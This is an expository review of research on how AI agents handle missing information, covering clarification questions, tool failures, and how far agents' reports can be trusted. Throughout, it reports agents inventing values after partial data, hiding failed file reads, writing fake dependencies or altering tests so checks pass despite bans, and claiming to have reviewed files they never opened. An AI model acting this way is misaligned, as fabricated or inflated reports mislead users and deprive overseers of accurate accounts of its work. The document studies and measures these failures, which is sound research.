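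Claude sometimes recognised a problem without acting on it, like the reasoning models that express doubt about a question but answer it anyway. In 45% of its failures of one type, it submitted its work after writing in its reasoning that it was stuck.

Training also improved the questions a 32-billion-parameter model asked. The researchers gave it 0.3 points for each relevant question and took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Leaving aside that final reward, asking a question raises the expected score if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The trained model also solved more tasks, and training on database tasks improved its questions on coding tasks. The tests used only 30 tasks of each type.

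In *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), only some of the missing details affect whether agents succeed. The researchers removed details from tool-use, office and coding tasks, then ran agents to see whether the removal always caused failure, sometimes did, or made no difference. The table shows how often agents asked at least one question and how much being able to ask raised the share of tasks they solved in at least one of three attempts, in percentage points.

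| Model | Tool use: asked / gain | Office: asked / gain | Coding: asked / gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% / +32.0 | 87% / +6.5 | 81% / +22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% / +32.0 | 79% / +5.9 | 11% / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% / +21.0 | 32% / +4.2 | 0% / −1.0 |

On the tool-use tasks, Claude gained as much from asking questions as GPT-5.2 did, while asking fewer. An LLM judge found needless questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. But on the coding tasks, only GPT-5.2 gained from asking, and the other two models hardly asked.

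Whether an agent asks in time also depends on what information is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four *harnesses*, the software that manages an agent's context and tools. With complete instructions, the agents completed 77.0% of the tasks, and 76.5% without breaking any rules. When the goal was missing, they completed only 12.5% without breaking any rules. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as which files were off limits, they completed 77.5% of the tasks but broke the unstated rule in every completed run.

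Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of a reply by replacing each run that contained a question with the same agent's results on the complete task. By this estimate, replies would raise success by 24 percentage points for missing goals but only 3 for missing restrictions. An agent can't make much progress without a goal, so it has a reason to ask for one, but it can continue without knowing about a restriction, so users can't rely on it to ask.

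The harness also affected how often agents asked for missing information. Averaged over the incomplete tasks, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and 8.5–10.7% in the other three, so a low rate of asking is not due to the model alone.

Newer models don't ask much more often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On information tasks, where users often left out requirements, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Across all tasks, only 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had omitted, while 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated. Some of the questions about stated requirements may have been welcome, since agents often asked for confirmation when users wanted to review an action first.

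The simulated user's replies were also sometimes unreliable, contradicting the task in 9% of cases. A mistaken reply can be worse than none, but the cost rule does not account for this.

### When a colleague has the document

The person who gave an agent its task may not have the missing information. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate private files had to work together. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the legal scenarios, a lead agent prepares a document with the help of two to four specialists. The lead agent can look up its colleagues in a directory and message them.

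When the task did not say who held the missing documents, lead agents often contacted nobody. Some noted that documents were missing and drafted without them, with one "treating the available records as the drafting basis". An agent working on an antitrust case listed an expert report and a spreadsheet as "not provided", but colleagues it had never contacted had both. When the task named the colleague who held a document, agents did ask for it.

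The agents could therefore ask, and some had noticed the gap, but they didn't consider that the document might be elsewhere. Their folder lacked epistemic closure, meaning that a document's absence from it was no evidence that the team didn't have it. Telling an agent who holds the document removes this difficulty, much as the "missing line" markers in AbsenceBench revealed where to look, so a test that does this can't show whether the agent would otherwise have looked for a holder.

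Sending a message did not always help. Some lead agents asked colleagues to analyse documents that only the lead held, and others submitted their work before the replies arrived. Shekkizhar et al. also found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check a colleague's factual claim, so a colleague's mistaken "I don't have access" could end the search. A user who knows where a document is can help by saying so in the instructions.

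### How often to interrupt

Agents can ask too little and still waste people's time, because many of the questions they do ask are poor ones. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested what happens when an agent may ask only a limited number of questions. They ran eight models on customer service and shopping tasks with simulated users who revealed details only when asked. An LLM judge scored each question for readability, from 0 to 20, and for its expected value, from 0 to 10. The cost to the user is

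cost of a question = 1 + (1 − readability/20) + (1 − value/10)

Suppose two questions both have a readability of 16. Asking a customer to approve a replacement might have a value of 9 and a cost of 1.3, while asking the customer to confirm their only order might have a value of 2 and a cost of 2.0. Two people compared conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they had a preference, they found the higher-cost conversation more tiring 75% of the time.

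The next table compares limits of one, two and three questions with no limit. The reward is the task score, from 0 to 100.

| Question limit | Reduction in cost to user | Reward lost | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

Limiting the number of questions can help because later questions achieve less. Questions after the third earned 1.8 points of reward per unit of cost, about half the average. A limit of three therefore benefits users who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of cost. Telling agents to ask sparingly was much less effective, reducing the cost by only 16%.

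Other results also favour asking fewer questions. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points on a measure of partial progress. When they told it that the user was waiting to answer questions, it asked 142 more and gained another 8.9 points, so the extra questions added less than half as much each, on average. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5 on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

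The argument against a limit is that agents already miss most of the information they need. In the shopping tasks, each user had about seven unstated requirements, and even agents with no limit obtained only 31% of them. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on mobile phones, agents asked for at most 44.3% of the information that only the user had. Requiring a clarification phase raised this share and the success rate, but also led to more unnecessary questions. Limits weren't worthwhile in the research tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested, where they reduced the cost by only 15.6% and lowered the reward by 3.1 points.

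The best limit on the number of questions depends on the model. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and scored 5.5 points higher than it did without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. If a unit of cost counts as much as three points of reward, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one.

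An agent can also check a question before sending it. In one version of the experiment, the agent compared each proposed question with a record of the user's earlier answers and its own tool results. Under the same limits, this check lowered the cost by another 13% with little loss of reward. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or below, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or above. Without the record, the check removed good and bad questions alike.

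These results depend on how much information users volunteer. With a limit of one question, the review raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points when simulated users revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the original benchmarks' instructions. Nobody has established which kind of simulated user is closer to real customers.

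## Working with files and tools that return too little

An agent with complete instructions can still run short of information partway through a task because a file won't open or a tool returns only some of the data. The gap is obvious when the agent gets an error message, but not when it gets a shortened table that looks normal. Unlike the models in AbsenceBench, the agent has no complete copy to compare the table with.

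### Breaking tools on purpose

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases, web requests and short commands, and made one tool fail at a chosen point in each run. The minimum number of tool calls ranged from two to seven across tasks, and each task had another route to the correct answer. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4. The Llama models are old and Haiku is small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

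The researchers ran each task three times with every kind of fault that suited it, for a total of 2,100 runs with a fault. An LLM judge compared the final answers with the correct ones. It counted an answer as invented if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result. The table shows the outcomes in percent. A second attempt at the same call worked half the time for temporary faults and never for lasting ones.

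| Fault | Duration | Correct | Invented | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Lasting | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Garbled output | Lasting | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission refused | Lasting | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | Temporary | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Network error | Temporary | 58.3 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| Login required | Lasting | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Command fails | Lasting | 55.6 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
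| Not found | Lasting | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
| Database locked | Temporary | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

An arithmetic mistake counts as an invented answer here, and an agent that produces nothing counts as honest, so the differences between faults are more informative than the rates. The rate for partial data is probably too low. In 17 of those 324 runs the agent never made the call that would have failed, and in another 84 the fault changed nothing, for example because the tool returned only one row. If all the invented answers came from the other 223 runs, the rate in those runs was about 56%.

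When agents were refused permission, they usually reported honestly that they had failed. They gave a definite answer in only 21.9% of these runs, but about 70% of those answers were invented. When they received partial data, they gave a definite answer in 77.8% of runs, and about half of those answers were invented.

The models also differed. DeepSeek-V4 invented an answer in 5.5% of its runs, Llama-3.1-70B in 18.7%, Haiku in 19.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the kind of fault matters more than the model, because the fault explains 6.1% of the variation in invention and the model explains 3.8%. Both shares are small. Even DeepSeek invented answers in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

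### Half the rows, reported as the total

In one run, the agent had to add up a company's revenue. The tool returned half the rows, which came to $32,000, and the agent reported this as the "total revenue across all rows". The correct total was $48,750.

The agent added correctly, but the question was about all the rows and the tool had returned only half of them. Min and colleagues found the same mistake when models treated a digest of highlights as a full list, but there the word "highlights" was a clue. Here the agent could only go on the lack of an error message, which was uninformative (a likelihood ratio of 1) because the tool would have reported no error whether it returned all the rows or half of them.

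The agent could not have corrected the total just by knowing that half the rows were missing. Doubling the sum gives $64,000, which is about $15,000 too high, while the original answer was about $17,000 too low. The agent needed to either get the other rows or say that its figure covered only some of them. A row count from a second source would have shown that rows were missing.

Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives them and bases its answer on them. When a tool returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Invention was less common when the agent had retried a failing call three or more times (7.0% of runs) than when it had retried once or not at all (20.7%). This is weak evidence that retrying helps, because a call that returns partial data doesn't visibly fail. The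 agent has little reason to retry it, so most of those runs fall into the low-retry group whether or not retrying helps.

### Changing only what the tool returns

Faults differ in several ways besides the data they return, so the researchers ran another experiment on 27 of the tasks. They made the same call fail at the same point and varied only what it returned.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Invented | Honest failure |
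|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A statement that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

This is the study's best evidence that partial data cause models to invent answers. DeepSeek invented answers in 25% of runs after partial data and in none after a denial. The effect was small for Llama-3.1-8B, which invented answers in 37% of runs after partial data and 33% after a denial.

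The last column hardly changes, so a plain denial did not make agents admit failure more often in this experiment. It did lead to more correct answers, presumably because agents that knew about the problem looked for another way to the answer. The empty result falls in between, and it can also mislead, since an agent that takes "no rows" to mean a total of zero gives a wrong answer.

Telling agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value reduced invention from 15% to 6% after a refused permission and from 13% to 7% when a login was required. With partial data, invention went from 38% to 40%. This is the pattern one would expect if the difficulty is noticing that data is missing, since even an agent willing to be honest cannot report a gap it has not noticed.

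Written reasoning seems to help agents notice. When the researchers had the agents act without first writing out their thoughts, invention rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data. The share of correct answers stayed the same, so the extra inventions replaced honest failures. But invention rose for every kind of fault, including those with an explicit error message, so reasoning must do more than reveal hidden gaps. (AbstentionBench found that training in reasoning made models abstain less, but it compared differently trained models, whereas here the same models worked with and without written reasoning.)

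A second model can check the work, but this has similar limits. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 watch for known mistakes after an error appeared, while a program checked whether the values in the final answer occurred in the tools' output and recalculated sums and averages. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once. Overall, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and invention fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data, invention fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the program alone did not reduce it, because it could check the answer only against the data the agent had received. In the revenue example, a program that adds up those rows also gets $32,000.

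### Files that agents cannot open

Noticing a gap is necessary for reporting it, but it is not sufficient. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested 11 models on 200 tasks in which the gap was usually plain. The tasks were of five kinds:

- The agent must answer from an attached file, but its tools for reading files return errors.
- The file opens, but its content is incomplete, ambiguous or irrelevant.
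- The file won't open, but the folder contains a readable decoy with a similar name.
- The agent must download a document and then do a second task, but has no download tool.
- The same, except that the document does not exist.

An LLM judge checked whether the agent's final response disclosed the problem. An agent that disclosed it counted as honest, so it could invent a file without penalty if it labelled the file as a placeholder. For some of the agents, the table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent did not disclose the problem. The decoy column counts a task only if the agent also gave an answer that matched the decoy. For the two download tasks, the second figure is how often the agent created a fake file without labelling it.

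| Model | Unreadable file | Unhelpful file | Decoy | No download tool: undisclosed / fake file | No such document: undisclosed / fake file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 67.5 | 40.0 | 55.0 / 22.5 | 42.5 / 25.0 |
| GPT-5 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 42.5 | 72.5 / 5.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 72.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 / 5.0 | 52.5 / 45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 65.0 | 47.5 / 17.5 | 60.0 / 52.5 |
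| Kimi K2 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 62.5 | 92.5 / 42.5 | 62.5 / 55.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 62.5 | 76.4 | 53.6 | 72.1 / 22.3 | 60.7 / 45.0 |

These were large models, several of them among the strongest of 2025. Ten of the 11 disclosed the problem less often when the file opened but didn't help than when it wouldn't open, which agrees with the tool-fault study. But they also didn't report many failures that they had clearly detected. In one case, an agent looked for the dose of a blood thinner, logged "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

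Guo and colleagues call this behaviour *agentic upward deception*, after employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Their definition compares the agent's report with the record of what it did. Let Φ be 1 if a task looks successful and 0 if it doesn't. Deception occurs when

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(record, goal)

so the report looks like success while the record shows failure. The definition doesn't mention intention, and an agent that sincerely mistook a decoy for the requested file would meet it. The word "deception" is therefore stronger than what the test measures.

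The instructions also pushed agents to give an answer. They stated that the attached file contained everything needed, and many required a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to report a problem. When the researchers removed the format requirement for three models, undisclosed failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5, and from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. Removing the task that followed the download made agents report the failed download somewhat more often, but they created fake files just as often or slightly more often.

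Instructing the models not to guess and to report any problem also helped. On tasks with attached files, this instruction lowered the rates for the same three models from 63.8% to 25.0%, from 77.5% to 30.0%, and from 83.3% to 50.0%. An instruction can work here because the agent has usually seen the error.

### Software that agents cannot obtain

Programs often need other software, called dependencies, to run. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up programs whose dependencies they could not obtain, for instance because the only copy was on a company's private server. The agents could make the program's tests pass only by writing a fake replacement or changing the tests.

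Without precautions, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna did this in all 16 of their runs. In an earlier comparison, asking the models to report whether the tests passed, rather than to make the tests pass, made no difference. The next table shows how many of 16 runs under different precautions ended with passing tests, which meant they ended with a fake.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
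|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| The general policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The policy with a ban on replacement software | 14 | 3 |
| The policy with the ban, and the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| A direct ban in its main instructions | 3 | 0 |
| The direct ban and the reporting tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

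Neither model used the reporting tool when it was the only precaution. The most effective combinations of precautions named the forbidden behaviour and gave the agent a way to stop. With the direct ban alone, Qwen created few fakes, but in its other 13 runs it worked until it reached the step limit. None of the precautions stopped either model from setting up a control program whose dependencies were available.

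These agents had noticed that the software was missing, as their logs show that they tried and failed to install it, then decided to build it. In an earlier experiment with a different harness, Qwen recalled an explicit ban on replacements and then described its own replacement as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

The 16 out of 16 should not be read as a rate of dishonesty. Programmers often write stand-ins for software they don't have, and the original instructions did not forbid it. Matter also judged each run by whether the tests passed, so an agent that built a stand-in and openly said so would still count as cheating. The sample is also small, since even 0 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%, and all these runs used the same two unobtainable packages.

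The same precautions worked less well in existing harnesses. In one called Repo2Run, Qwen passed the tests in all 16 runs despite the ban and the option to report. Cheating stopped only after Matter changed how the agent chose its actions, replaced the main prompt and stopped reminding the agent after every step to pass the tests.

### Questions about missing images

Developers test for missing inputs too, and publish some results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. For the GPT-5 card (August 2025), OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about images. The older reasoning model o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. When the web browsing tool was broken, the rates were 61% and 11%.

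OpenAI attributes the improvement to training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting that they could not be done. The training included broken tools and requests with important content removed, so it closely resembled the tests. On AbstentionBench, which covers many other kinds of unanswerable question, recall rose only from 44% to 53%. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 hid 62.5% of its failures to read a file, which also suggests that the training did not generalize to every situation.

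The improvement did not last either. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the next models did much worse when the image was missing, and the result depended on how strictly the prompt specified the answer format.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |

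OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized instructions such as "Only output an integer" over abstaining. This can only be part of the explanation, because the rate also rose by 20 points with lenient formats. Still, it matches what happened when Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement. Someone who needs a fixed format can reduce the conflict by including a value that means "input missing".

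Anthropic has a similar test with two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for work with a tool the model doesn't have, and the other refers to an attachment or other text that isn't there. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model made things up 15.2% of the time when a tool was missing and 6.2% of the time when text was missing. For missing tools, the rate was 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 38.2% for the smaller Haiku 4.5, so a larger model is not necessarily more reliable. Earlier models often presented made-up tool results as real.

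These tests come from the companies that built the models, and they cover inputs that are wholly absent or tools that plainly fail. They don't measure what a frontier model does when it receives only half a table. Later cards also give less detail. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the model is less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task, but gives no rate. The safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) don't include the test with missing images. The card reports that GPT-5.4 asks for much less context than GPT-5.2 in conversations about health, and it lists "poorer context-seeking when information may be missing" among the model's main weaknesses.

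## What a report of "nothing found" is worth

When an agent reviews some files and reports no problems, the person who asked for the review will probably conclude that there are none. This is an argument from ignorance, and its strength depends on how much of the files the agent read, which the person usually knows only from the agent's own report.

Unlike the experiments with broken tools and unreadable files, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) gave agents work they were able to do and checked whether they did it. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, looks for *overclaims*, which are reports of work that the agent did not do, according to its own record. An agent that says it read a file it never opened has overclaimed, regardless of its reasons or the quality of the rest of its work.

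### Reviews that agents could have finished

The benchmark has five tasks, each with planted defects.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the configuration of a company's servers | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check mathematical proofs before sign-off | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next two weeks from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

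One defect in the backlog is a nightly backup that reports success although its remote copy has failed for weeks. The files for each task fit in the context window of each of the eight proprietary models, so those agents didn't have to skip files for lack of room. The prompts asked agents to say how they had scoped their review.

A program searched the record of each run for lines that occur in only one file. This test was lenient, because a file counted as touched if the agent had seen just one of its unique lines. If the agent missed any files, an LLM judge compared its final report with the list of missed files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, not disclosed it, or claimed to have read everything.

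Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involve code, for a total of 1,140 runs. The first four columns of figures give percentages of all runs. The last gives the percentage of incomplete reviews that were misleading, meaning that the agent claimed full coverage or did not disclose the gap.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted gap | Gap undisclosed | Claimed full coverage falsely | Incomplete reviews that misled |
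|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 48.0 | 82.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 59.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0 | 13.0 | 1.0 | 39.0 | 75.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 54.0 | 8.0 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22.0 | 3.0 | 31.0 | 44.0 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18.0 | 8.0 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.0 | 3.0 | 22.0 | 34.0 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 15.0 | 30.0 | 55.0 | 85.0 |
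| GLM-5.3 | 40.0 | 21.0 | 8.0 | 31.0 | 65.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 35.0 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 42.0 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 42.0 | 82.5 |
| All | 32.1 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 35.9 | 80.4 |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the runs, and 80.4% of those runs produced misleading reports. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but wrote that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but did not disclose that it had never opened 85 of them.

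An agent's claim of full coverage was therefore weak evidence that its review was complete. Agents made the claim in 52.8% of the incomplete reviews. Even if they had also made it in every complete one, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.528, or about 1.9. That raises the probability that a review was complete from 32% to 47%, so more than half of the claims were false. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed full coverage about as often as those that had read almost all of it.

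### What a clean report leaves

The planted defects make it possible to calculate what a clean report is worth. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

As an illustration, suppose there is a 30% chance that the files contain a certain defect, and that agents never report a defect that isn't there. If an agent's report doesn't mention the defect, the odds that it exists are multiplied by the share of such defects that agents miss. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2%, so the remaining probability is

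0.3 × 0.582 / (0.3 × 0.582 + 0.7) = 20%

The table repeats this for the other cases.

| What the agent did | Defects missed | Probability of the defect after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Read all the evidence for the defect | 16.8% | 7% |
| Touched every file | 32.4% | 12% |
| Missed files and did not disclose it | 42.0% | 15% |
| Missed files and claimed full coverage | 58.2% | 20% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 76.8% | 25% |
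| Did not read all the evidence | 98.2% | 30% |

A user who reads only the final report can't distinguish the 12% case from the 20% case, because in both the agent may say that it read everything. The rows mix tasks of different difficulty, so the differences between them aren't due only to reading less. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But a user who knows about the gap can have someone check the remaining files.

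Even careful reading leaves a substantial risk of missing a defect. For a report of "nothing found" to lower the chance of a defect from 30% to below 5%, the review would have to catch about 88% of such defects, but agents that had seen all the evidence caught 83.2%. Smyth and colleagues looked at why a model might certify a faulty proof it has read, and found that the model often restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form and then wrote that it had checked every step. It may have recognised the argument instead of checking it, though this is only an interpretation of the model's output.

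The same calculation works for the judges of clinical notes, using the detection and false alarm rates that Fox and colleagues measured. If a note has a 30% chance of containing an omission, that chance falls to 29.6% after a pass from the best whole-note judge, 25% after a pass from the pipeline, and 22% after a pass from the evolved prompt. If the 30% refers only to critical omissions, it falls to 21% with the pipeline and 16% with the evolved prompt. A doctor who stops reading notes because a judge has passed them would have very little evidence that the notes are complete.

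### Giving the work to subagents

Some agents can start *subagents*, which do part of the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, forbidding subagents in half the runs and requiring them in the other half. The figures are percentages.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched | 86.9 | 97.3 |
| Lines read | 67.0 | 87.3 |
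| Planted defects reported | 49.9 | 69.6 |
| Reviews left incomplete | 57.0 | 32.5 |
| Incomplete reviews that misled | 80.7 | 93.8 |
| All reviews that misled | 46.0 | 30.5 |

Subagents clearly improved the work. In the example with a 30% prior, a clean report would leave 18% without them and 12% with them.

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents do not improve honesty, because a larger share of the incomplete reviews was misleading when subagents were required. The last row, calculated from their counts, is more encouraging: users would receive a third fewer misleading reports. The share among incomplete reviews is also hard to interpret, because requiring subagents changed which reviews stayed incomplete. Claude Opus 5, for example, left only six reviews incomplete. A lead agent may also not know that a subagent skipped a file, in which case it passes on a false report without checking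 it.

### Why agents might overclaim

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, both about training. One is *specification gaming*, in which a model satisfies the measure used in training without serving the measure's purpose. If graders see only the final report, an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims to have read everything, and training would then teach agents to claim they read everything.

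The other is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model learns an aim that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. Perhaps the training tasks were so short that agents always did the work they reported. Training would then have rewarded "finish the work" and "report that the work is finished" equally, and the two aims would lead to different behaviour only on long, tedious tasks.

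The two explanations suggest different remedies. If graders are rewarding false claims, they need to see the record of what the agent did, but if false claims never arose in training, developers need to add tasks on which agents are likely to stop early. The study tests neither explanation, though OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. But the GPT-5.6 models came after OpenAI had trained models on impossible tasks, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

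These rates come from demanding reviews and should not be applied to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. They used only five tasks, and results varied widely between them. A targeted search is sometimes a better method than opening every file, but it does not justify an agent's claim to have read everything.

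### Work reports in real projects

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a sample of 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with the record of the work. In 162 reports (37.2%), the agent made at least one false or unsupported claim about its actions or results, and 100 of those reports contained more than one. This category is broader than overclaims, because it includes mistaken technical explanations and promises about how the software will behave.

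The researchers examined 339 other claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, to find out what kinds of claim go wrong. In 69.3%, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Often it had run a real check that did not cover the claim. One agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program. The test passed, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the next attempt hung. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version.

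An agent ran a program that checks code for errors, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". It saw no errors and reported "All clean." This is a clear example of an argument from ignorance. The filter would have hidden most error messages, so seeing none was only weak evidence that the code had no errors. A later check found a formatting error.

After users challenged a claim, they needed a median of three more messages to deal with the mistake. However, the challenged claims overrepresent errors that users can notice, and all the conversations come from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs. Results may differ for company projects.

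A second model can check a report much better if it also has the record. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the report and the record, along with instructions based on the kinds of error they had found, and it flagged 87.0% of the unfaithful claims. With a one-line request instead of those instructions, it flagged 59.7%. About a fifth of all the claims were unfaithful. Among the claims left unflagged, 3.3% were unfaithful with the detailed instructions and 9.8% with the one-line request. The researchers who designed the method also supplied the correct labels, so the labels and the method may share mistakes. Even so, a pass from this checker is far more informative than a pass from the judges of clinical notes.

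### Searches that stop too early

Agents also stop long before they run out of time or permitted steps. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that pursue cases on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent said it was finished when required work remained. Agents clearly claimed completion in 717 final summaries, and 32% of these claims were false.

Search is especially prone to this, because nothing in the results shows when a search is complete. *SearchAtlas* (2026) notes that search agents may settle on an answer without checking all the conditions in the question, citing several studies, including one by Ko and colleagues on "illusory completion". *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of shopping agents, calls a related failure "premature search closure". In all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the study's hardest tasks, the model stopped on the first of 88 pages of results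 and bought a product that met the requirements but was not the best one. Agents often declared that they had searched enough in both successful and failed attempts, so the declaration is little help to a user.

The most detailed measurements come from tests of newer models. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every document that meets a condition, such as all medical papers that report a certain drug reaction. The ten collections range from 4,676 to 290,956 documents, and about 5% of the documents match. The table gives average results on random halves of the collections. The middle column shows how much text the agent processed and wrote, as a multiple of the collection's length.

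| Agent | Matching documents found | Text processed and written | Share of listed documents that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 62.8% | 0.06 | 64.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 69.6% | 0.08 | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with subagents | 81.9% | 2.56 | 60.9% |
| A program that has GPT-6-Luna read everything | 80.8% | 1.61 | 43.5% |

All three agents had F1 scores of 93–94% on samples of 100 documents, half of them matching, so judging the documents was not the main difficulty. On the full collections, the two GPT agents read a few documents, wrote rules to pick out similar ones, and ran the rules over the rest. Their recall fell to about 50%, while Claude's hardly changed because it had subagents read most of the documents in many of the tasks. The program that read every document found nearly as many matches as Claude for less than a tenth of the cost, but it also listed more documents that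 didn't match.

The agent finds some documents by using rules, without reading them. On the largest collection, about three quarters of GPT-6.1-Sol's correct answers were documents whose text never appeared in its record. Reading therefore matters less here than in OverclaimBench, where agents almost never reported a defect without seeing all the evidence for it.

In 184 of 200 runs, the GPT agents' final message did not mention that the search was incomplete. Claude acknowledged that its results might be incomplete in 72 of 100 runs and mentioned a narrower limitation in another 27. A user who assumed that a list without a caveat was complete would therefore trust the GPT agents' lists more, even though they were less complete. The agents ran in different harnesses, which may account for part of the difference.

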